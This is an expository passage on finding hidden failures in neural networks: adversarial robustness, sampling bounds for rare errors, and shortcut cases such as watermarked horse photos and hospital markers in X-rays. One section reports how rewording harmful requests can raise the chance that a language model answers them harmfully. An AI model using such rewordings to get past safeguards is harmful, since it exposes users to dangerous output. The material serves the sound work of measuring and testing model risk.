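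Suppose a classifier separates an inner sphere from an outer one by measuring each point's distance from the center, but ignores some of the coordinates. A tester can move a point along the outer sphere so that more of its length lies in the ignored coordinates, which shrinks the measured distance until the classifier wrongly answers "inner". This attack fails on the inner sphere, because shrinking the measured distance leaves the answer at "inner", which is correct. However, the tester can add length in the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier will still answer "inner", which is now wrong. Both failures come from ignoring those coordinates, but a tester who used only perturbations that preserve the true label would miss the second and report that the inner sphere was safe.

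### When robustness is the fault

Training a network to resist perturbations can also make it insensitive. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this on MNIST, where networks withstand much larger perturbations than on other image tasks. For each digit, they searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it as far as the perturbation budget allowed. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

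With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, which lets each pixel change by up to 0.4 on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, the automatic method changed the label people gave a digit in 37% of cases, and editing by hand changed it in 88%. With a limit of 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%. A perturbation that is small by this measure can therefore turn one digit into another, and a network that keeps its original answer is then wrong.

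The more robust networks were wrong more often. On successful changes within 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while one adversarially trained at that budget never agreed with them. The image samples were small, but networks trained at a series of budgets showed the same trend, and even those trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network.

One of the networks came with a mathematical proof that at least 87% of its answers on the test set would stay correct under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits, it agreed with the original labels 96% of the time, but with people's labels for the altered digits only about 60% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the network's answer will not change, and assumes that the correct label will not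 change either.

Choosing a better budget does not remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise of the same ℓ2 size but leaves the bird plainly visible. A network that ignores all changes of that size will miss the pineapple, while one that responds to them may misclassify the noisy goldfinch. A distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid this dilemma. However, Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, since anyone who had it could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

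Their experiments cover only MNIST, and changes of 1/255 to a photograph are far too small to replace an object. Results with larger changes need more careful interpretation. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 32/255 could move a CIFAR-10 image most of the way from one class to another, and in which changes of 25/255 misled human labellers. This affects how to read the last row of the table above. When an attack at 32/255 succeeds against an adversarially trained network by altering predictive features, people may see some of those features too, and the network's new answer may be reasonable.

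Ordinary testing doesn't reveal excessive robustness because some features are robust and predictive but irrelevant. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and no perturbation within 0.4 changes it much. The sky plays the same role in the castle images, and PGD would reveal no fault in a network that relied only on the sky and had no pixel terms. Tramèr and colleagues tried to discourage such rules by adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, though those trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

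## Random sampling

To estimate how often a network will err in use, a tester draws inputs at random from a stated distribution, finds the correct answer for each, and counts the errors. PGD can show that a network makes an error close to a particular photograph, but it doesn't provide this estimate.

### The failure rate and its margin of error

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs in some distribution, and a tester draws n of them independently. The share of failures in the sample estimates p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the sky network makes ten errors on 1,000 photographs, the estimate is 1% and the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. An exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size or design, so the method works on any system that a tester can run and whose outputs the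 tester can check.

Rare failures take more inputs to measure. When the failure rate p is small, the standard error of an estimate from n random inputs is about 1/√(np) as a share of p, where np is the expected number of failures. Reducing this to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, which means 10,000 inputs if the network fails on 1% of them and 10 million if it fails on one in 100,000.

Often the tester sees no failures at all. The probability of that is (1 − p)ⁿ, because each of the n trials has to succeed. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

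(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the tester can rule out failure rates above 0.1% but not lower ones. A network that fails once in 10,000 inputs would pass this test 74% of the time. At a million inputs a day, a 0.1% failure rate means a thousand failures.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. It would have to test-drive its car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying. By the 3/n bound, it would need 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident.

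### Noise around a single image

A random test can draw its inputs from real data, such as photographs of castles and palaces, or from noisy copies of one photograph. The error rate on real data estimates how well the network will do on more data of that kind, while the error rate on noisy copies describes how the network behaves around that one photograph.

In practice, random changes of 0.04 per pixel never flip the sky network's answer, although the worst change of that size, which PGD searches for, always does. Noise can still help estimate how close such errors are. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) showed that the error rate under larger noise roughly predicts the distance to the nearest adversarial error.

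In their argument, an image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its space has 3,072 dimensions. They add Gaussian noise to a correctly classified image x₀, moving every value independently by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and assume that the noise leaves the correct label unchanged. If the classifier is linear, its boundary is flat, and all the errors lie in the half-space on the far side.

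Let d be the distance from x₀ to the boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. The error rate μ is the probability that it exceeds d, so μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Rearranging gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

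With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 from x₀. The typical distance of the noisy copies from x₀ is σ times the square root of the number of dimensions, or 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 picture. They are much further away than the nearest error because noise parallel to the boundary adds to their distance without bringing them closer to it. So a linear model that gets 1% of these copies wrong must also make an error more than 20 times closer to x₀ than the copies typically are. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

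The same formula applies to the castle example because its score is linear in the pixels. Lowering each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.03 moves the cloudy castle to the boundary, an ℓ2 distance of 3. For noise to flip 1% of the copies, σ would have to be 3/2.33, or about 1.3 per pixel. If black and white are 1 apart, that much noise would obscure the photograph.

### How closely real networks follow the formula

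A neural network's boundary is not flat, so Ford and colleagues measured how far real networks depart from the formula. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training and with training on noisy images, as well as an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most results lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with its nearest errors further away than its performance in noise would suggest. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the measured distances are upper limits on the true distances.

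One ImageNet photograph of a panda shows both how well the formula fits and its limits. With σ = 0.08, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is 0.246 from the photograph. A targeted search found one at 0.189, whereas typical noisy copies were about 31 away. However, a search for any wrong answer found one at 0.024, which the network classified as an indri, a kind of lemur. The poodle rate doesn't measure how close the other classes are, so a tester who relies on the rate of one kind of error can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

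Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. If the error rate μ under noise is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distance reaches this limit when the boundary is flat. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. Raising that median distance to 0.5 would require an error rate below about 3 in 10 million. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to the limit, so they could hardly have become more robust around noisy images without making fewer errors in noise. The theorem covers only the noisy copies. For the clean photograph, the evidence is the measured fit to the formula.

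### Whether adversarial errors are a separate phenomenon

Ford and colleagues found that the errors PGD found lay at about the distances expected from the networks' error rates in noise if the boundary were nearly flat. In two-dimensional slices through the image space, an error found by PGD and one found by noise often lay in the same connected region. Both results count against the idea that networks have isolated pockets of error that ordinary testing misses, which people have often suspected because adversarial errors lie so close to correctly classified images.

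Training results support the connection too. Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network more accurate in noise, and training on noisy images made networks somewhat more resistant to PGD. Several published defences had made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the errors, and these did not improve accuracy in noise. Testing them on random noise would have revealed the problem with little computation.

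The connection has exceptions. Ford and colleagues found that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations but did no better in noise, because its boundary is far from flat. Resistance to noise and PGD also does not extend to every visible change. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe contrast change, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

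The half-space picture also does not explain why the boundary lies where it does. It could be close to the image because of a faint predictive pattern, as Ilyas and colleagues propose, or because of one of Nakkiran's quirks. Errors of both kinds can belong to the same region as the errors in noise. A tester who wants to know what rule the network learned can therefore use this work to find out how near the errors are, but not which features cause them.

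A network that makes no errors in a random noise test may still have an adversarial error nearby. Suppose noise with σ = 0.1 is added to a CIFAR-10 picture 3,000 times and the network is right every time. The error rate is then below 0.1%, and for a linear model the formula implies only that the nearest error is more than 0.31 away. Showing that it is at least 1 away would take an impractically large number of random trials, since the corresponding error rate is about 10⁻²³.

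### Splitting a rare failure into commoner steps

With plain sampling, nearly all the test inputs are ones the network handles well. Statisticians have ways to estimate a small probability with fewer trials, and Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied one of them, multi-level splitting, to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. The method needs a score that shows how close the network is to failing on an input, such as the right answer's lead over the best wrong one.

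The method starts with a random sample, say 10,000 inputs, and keeps the 10% that are closest to failure. The least close of these sets a threshold. The method copies the kept inputs until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that takes it below the threshold. It again keeps the closest 10%, and continues until some inputs fail. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the failure rate, so six stages of 10% correspond to a rate of one in a million.

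Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network should satisfy 500 properties, but exact methods had already shown that 172 of them can be violated. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs per property found no violations for eight of those 172. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328, and a typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. The two methods gave closely matching estimates for the properties that plain sampling could measure well.

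### Random testing and guided search on trained agents

Splitting depends on near misses, but many tests show only whether a system passed or failed. Uesato and colleagues faced this problem with two simulated agents that had learned by trial and error, one driving a car and one keeping a humanoid body upright. The final humanoid agent typically fell once in 110,000 episodes, which left almost no failures to learn from. Earlier versions of each agent had failed much more often, so the researchers used training records to build a predictor of which starting conditions lead to failure. They then drew many starting conditions at random and ran the final agent on those the predictor rated most dangerous.

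A search that favors suspected failures finds them quickly but exaggerates how common they are. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each trial by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the tester's. Suppose a tester suspects that weather causes the sky network's errors and fills half of a 1,000-photograph sample with exceptions, which are only 1% of the data. Each exception gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The network gets all 500 exceptions wrong, but they count as ten errors, so the estimated error rate is the correct 1%.

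The table gives the number of episodes each approach needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents.

| Agent and aim | Random testing | Guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: estimate the rate within a factor of 3, at 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: estimate the rate within a factor of 3, at 95% confidence | 510,000 | 15,000 |

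The humanoid agent had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, so even a random test with as many episodes would have had more than a 5% chance of missing every failure. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of that agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The guided estimates led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have chosen.

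The guided approach assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If the agent fails in a new way on inputs that the predictor rates as safe, the search will seldom try those inputs, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running a plain random test, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Rare outputs of language models

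Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, since people send them billions of messages a day. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) to three small models to study how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. For reference values, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples for each model and source of sequences. They gave each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

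Two of their methods searched for inputs that produce the token and used importance sampling to correct the rate. Another method split the model's internal state on each input into two parts and recombined every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones without finding an input that produces the token. The search methods performed best, and recombination did better than a fixed guess. Wu and Hilton point out that search can still fail where estimation is easy. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function give a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to work out by treating the outputs as random.

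The methods ranked differently when the scoring changed. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities, partly because their score is undefined for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester in practice would not have those probabilities. Without the adjustment, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombination gave estimates that were too high. A version of multi-level splitting that works on the model's internal state came closest to the true values on average, though its errors varied more from token to token. It did best or tied for best when over- and underestimates counted about equally, but recombination did better when underestimates counted for much more. Wu and Hilton's score, for instance, gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate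 ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. The reference values are also rough for the rarest tokens, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

In those experiments, the inputs varied and the model always gave its top choice. A deployed model usually samples its answers at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

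Importance sampling matched the estimates from those 10,000 answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is imprecise for the rarest answers, because ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The estimates also depend heavily on wording, so even a very precise rate for one phrasing is a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording one request to the model Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

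Forecasting tries to cover phrasings that the tester hasn't seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability p that each of 100 to 1,000 queries would produce a given harmful output, and converted it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory suggests that the highest scores should follow a straight line,

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where ψ is the score that only one query in n exceeds. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the most dangerous query among as many as 90,000.

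On average, the forecasts of that query's probability missed by 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores missed by 2.4 powers of ten. The straight-line forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while the simpler method's forecasts were too low in 72%. Most of these tests used the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but doesn't count other ways of giving the same information. The forecasts also depend on users sending the same kinds of queries as the tester did.

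In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method that does not require searching for a harmful version of the model. They generate many answers in parallel and pause them at intervals to copy partial answers of rare kinds and drop some of the common kinds. They adjust the weights so that the expected estimate stays correct. On a toxic output with a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, one version averaged 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. But the standard deviation between runs was 2.07 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability, and the method was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. The average of the 40 runs has a standard error of about 26%, so it came within 1% of the probability partly by luck.

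Liu and colleagues also found that samples drawn to produce one kind of failure can miss neighbouring ones. They set up several methods to estimate the probability of one rare output, then widened the definition of that output and reused the same samples. At the widest definition, two importance-sampling methods, including the one from Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low. The versions of Liu and colleagues' own method that used the model's internal state were within 2%. A plain random sample remains valid for any failure the tester thinks of later.

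*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines rare event analysis to include both estimating the frequency of rare outputs and studying their structure. Knowing their frequency is not enough to identify the rule that produces them.

### When the test data share the shortcut

Random sampling cannot reveal a shortcut that holds without exception in both the training and test data. If the castle data contain no exceptions, the sky and shape networks agree on every photograph a tester can draw. Splitting and importance sampling don't help either, because they estimate the failure rate under the same distribution, and that rate is zero. Webb and colleagues accept that failures may occur on inputs that have zero probability under the chosen distribution.

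Adding random noise to the photographs doesn't help distinguish the two networks in this example. The networks follow different rules, but as long as every sky matches its building, their scores are equal on each photograph and on all its noisy copies, because noise doesn't replace the sky. Noise can be used to measure how far a photograph is from an error.

Real data usually contain some exceptions, which make the argument too strong. If exceptions occur with frequency r, a tester needs about 3/r photographs for a 95% chance of drawing at least one, by the same calculation that gives the 3/n bound. If one photograph in 100,000 is an exception, the tester needs about 300,000 photographs. The tester must also record the weather. Suppose that 1,000 photographs include ten exceptions and the network gets exactly those ten wrong. If its errors were unrelated to the sky, the chance that all ten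 would fall on those photographs would be less than one in 10²³. This is strong evidence that the errors are linked to the weather, though not to the sky in particular.

A tester can also sample from a different distribution. If photographs pair buildings and weather independently, half of the photographs are exceptions, and the sky network gets them wrong. Ten random photographs would then include at least one error 99.9% of the time. Testing on scans from other hospitals similarly revealed the shortcut in the chest X-ray classifier described earlier. Random sampling can therefore expose a shortcut, but someone has to choose a distribution in which the shortcut fails.

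Wu and Hilton discuss a way of doing this without guessing the shortcut. A tester would define a distribution that gives nonzero probability to every input that could occur in use, and then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident on a meaningless input. Their experiments are far from that goal, since they cover only single-token outputs from small models, on sequences of independently drawn tokens.

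## Manual inspection of errors and examples

When a random sample contains errors, someone can check whether they have something in common, such as the wrong sky in the ten misclassified images of castles and palaces. Manual inspection usually has four steps.

1. Collect examples. These are often inputs that the network got wrong, but they can also be inputs that strongly activate one part of it, or records of how it reached an answer.
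2. Group the examples that look alike.
3. Guess a rule that would explain a group, and word it precisely enough for someone else to decide which new inputs it covers.
4. Find or make new inputs that the rule covers, and compare the network's answers with the ones the rule predicts.

The first three steps produce only a proposed rule. Suppose eight of the ten misread photographs show trees. If eight in ten of all the photographs also show trees, this is no evidence that trees are linked to the errors. Checking this requires looking at more than the misread photographs.

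Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, turned the fourth step into a measurement. They subtracted a network's accuracy on new images that fit the guess from its accuracy on the whole class, and counted the guess as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. The sky network classifies 99% of castles correctly and does equally well on castles with trees, so a guess about trees has a gap of zero. The gap is 99 points for castles under a clear sky, and also for castles with hard shadows, because they are the same photographs. A large gap therefore confirms where a network fails but not which feature causes the failure.

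### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns and passes the summary to a linear model. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%.

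To see what each answer depended on, Lapuschkin and colleagues worked backwards through the model and divided its output score among the pixels, so that the shares added up to the score. They displayed the shares as a heatmap, which highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small line of text there naming their source, which researchers had not noticed in almost a decade of using the dataset. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a copyright watermark.

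The heatmap suggested that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag to recognise horses, and Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. The second edit is stronger evidence, because removing a tag might spoil the picture in some other way, but there is no particular reason to expect damage to a picture of a car to make the classifier label it a horse.

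People call such faults "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse from around 1900 that seemed able to count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face.

The tag can explain only some of the classifier's answers, since four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to group the heatmaps by similarity and found four patterns. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, one on tags in upright pictures, and one on tags in wide pictures.

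The grouping also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating their border pixels. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and one group of heatmaps concentrated on it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

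### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

The pneumonia classifier described at the start comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the scans had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random scan with pneumonia a higher score than a random scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, but ranking the scans by hospital alone gave 0.861.

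A network trained on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new scans pooled from both hospitals, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. It scored 0.815 on scans from the third system, in Indiana. These results suggest that the network was partly recognising the hospital. Heatmaps from a second network, trained to identify the hospital, showed that one possible cue was the metal token technicians place on the patient to mark left or right.

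Zech and colleagues tested the suspicion by building five training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The network trained with equal rates had an AUC of 0.739 on data from the two hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on Indiana. This is good evidence that the network trained with unequal rates used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

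Noticing a token in a scan does not show that the network needed it to identify the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token might have left most of the shortcut in place. Another network could tell without error which of two Mount Sinai departments had taken a scan. The researchers later went through the images themselves, and only then saw that one department's scanners stored pictures with black and white reversed.

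In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined networks like those researchers were then proposing for diagnosing COVID-19. The training scans of patients with COVID-19 came from one collection and those of patients without it from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. The networks lost half their predictive performance on scans from other hospitals. Heatmaps often highlighted left-right markers, the edges of the picture and the shoulders, none of which shows the disease.

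DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative scan. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the scan that received the marker typical of positive scans, and fell for the other. To check whether any pasted patch would have the same effect, they also swapped random patches of the same size, which changed the predictions significantly less. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of a scan also raised the predicted odds, as expected if the network used the patient's position.

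They warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, the patient's position differed between positive and negative scans in both of their datasets. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) makes the related point that editing the suspected feature can expose a shortcut even when no unbiased test set exists.

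Hospital shortcuts persist in newer models. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reviews PathoROB, a test that Kömen and colleagues ran in 2026 on 20 large networks for microscope images of tissue, using 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several networks' internal representations grouped the patches more strongly by centre than by biology. The review notes that finding such information inside a network does not prove that the network relies on it. Kömen and colleagues therefore controlled how strongly centre and label were correlated, much as Zech and colleagues had done, and linked greater access to the technical cues with more errors.

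### Errors that were not errors

The first step can go wrong if the collected "errors" are correct answers with faulty labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large network made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. A panel of five judged each answer that no earlier panel had assessed and discussed any disagreement. Sometimes one member had seen something the other four had missed. For example, the network had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no other taxi markings. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of taxis there, and found the same model and style of number plate.

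The panel judged 298 of the 676 answers to be correct or unclear, or to have a faulty label. The other 378, or 56%, were real errors. About 40% of those were major, meaning they would be obviously wrong to a person who understood the classes. For a second network, the panel reviewed 198 new apparent mistakes and found that 92 were correct or had a faulty label. The panel saw only photographs for which a network's answer differed from the label, so it would have missed any wrong label that matched the network's answer.

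Even this complete review did not produce a short list of rules. The panel attributed 78% of the first network's real errors to confusion between similar things, but most pairs of confused classes came up only once or twice, and none more than five times. It classed 14% as spurious correlations, in which the network seemed to have used the surroundings or had given an answer unlike anything in the picture. That classification is a guess about the rule the network learned. For example, the network called one hammer a shovel, and the ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. This suggests a rule about upright tools, but testing this would require more photographs of upright hammers, and the validation set has no others.

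### Guessing what one unit responds to

People can also inspect a network one unit at a time. In an image network, a unit is usually a filter that the network applies at every position in the picture. To guess what a unit responds to, people look at the photographs that activate it most, or at synthetic images made to activate it. A program makes a synthetic image by starting from noise and following the gradient that raises the unit's activation. This resembles PGD, but no perturbation budget keeps the image close to a photograph.

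*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared how well natural and synthetic images help people predict what activates a unit in a convolutional network. Ten participants looked at example images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time with natural examples and 82% with synthetic ones. With no examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 participants, people with experience of convolutional networks did no better than people without it. With only one example, accuracy was 73% for natural images and 65% for synthetic ones.

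That task was easy by design, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's responses. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict the effect of a change, which is harder. They covered a square patch of a photograph in one of two places and asked 323 online participants which version would activate the unit more. Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic examples, 66% with natural ones and 60% with none. Always choosing the version that left the main object more visible would have scored 63%. The examples therefore improved predictions only slightly, and natural images no longer had an advantage over synthetic ones.

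Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the easier task again, with more than 1,900 participants and 767 units from nine networks. Accuracy with natural examples was about 80% across the networks, and the larger and newer ones were no easier to understand. For two networks, they replaced the most extreme photographs in the question with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Accuracy fell sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones.

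The examples that activate a unit most strongly give people a fair idea of what it responds to most, but little idea of how it responds to other inputs. A single unit may also be the wrong thing to study, since a network can spread a feature over many units.

### Tools that group errors

Sorting thousands of errors by hand is slow, so researchers have written programs that look for groups of similar images on which a network often fails. Johnson and colleagues tested whether two such tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, help people guess correctly where a network fails. They showed groups of 20 images to 15 computer science students and asked where the network failed to detect an object such as a giraffe or a train. For comparison, some groups were random errors. The students made 180 guesses, and the researchers found enough new images to test 136 of them.

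| Source of the images | Guesses that proved correct |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The study was small, and the rates depend on the 20-point threshold, but the three ranked in the same order at every threshold the researchers tried.

Guesses were no more likely to be correct when the group of images looked coherent. Guesses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all guesses from the two tools. The way a tool selects images can explain this. Suppose a network misses 10% of all giraffes and also 10% of the 300 giraffes behind fences. A tool that looks for similar errors may then display 20 of the 30 missed giraffes behind fences together, even though fences don't affect how often the network misses giraffes.

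Newer tools also generate the descriptions. *HiBug2* (2025) generates attributes such as colour or setting and searches for combinations on which a network does badly. It found about 500 groups of errors for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose failure patterns and a second model, which handles both images and text, to check them against regions of the pictures. *VISLIX* (2025) uses AI models to explain individual errors and then summarise the explanations. It filters the explanations before summarising them because some are inconsistent or invented.

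Long lists of candidates need stricter checks. If a tool tested 500 groups at the usual 5% significance level and none of them were real, about 25 would pass by chance. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) addresses this problem for descriptions of behaviour written by a language model. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those a tester accepts.

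### When AI models read the failures

Researchers can now also use language models to read through errors. This is most useful for agents, language models that carry out a task in many steps, because the record of one failed run can be very long. In some datasets, people have marked the step that caused each failure, so researchers can check a model's explanation against it.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The best of its three methods, using models from early 2025, named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. Newer models are much more capable but still often disagree about causes. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each looked for the step that caused the failure in 1,496 failed runs. All three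 agreed on 766 runs (51%), and two of the three agreed on another 346. People reviewed the remaining 384. Even when all three models agree, they may be making the same mistake.

A common mistake is to blame the step where the failure becomes visible. *AgentTether* (2026) examined 78 failed runs of a banking agent, using a list of the actions each task required. In 62 of them, the first wrong action came before the final failure, and the median distance between the two over all 78 runs was four required steps. In *AgentTrace* (2026), a language model that read the whole record made 173 errors, and in 47% of them it chose the step where the failure appeared. The paper's tool, which traces how each step depends on earlier ones, ranked the right step first in 94.9% of 550 cases.

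These studies examine what went wrong in a single run. A pattern across many runs needs to be tested on new runs, as in *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), which studied agents that look for the cause of faults in large software systems. The agents repeatedly failed to gather the decisive evidence, misread it, or overrode it with unfounded reasoning. The researchers built defences against these problems and tried them on other datasets and models. In one new incident, the original agent focused on a service that was always noisy and never examined the storage system. With the defences, the agent examined the storage system and found the faulty part.

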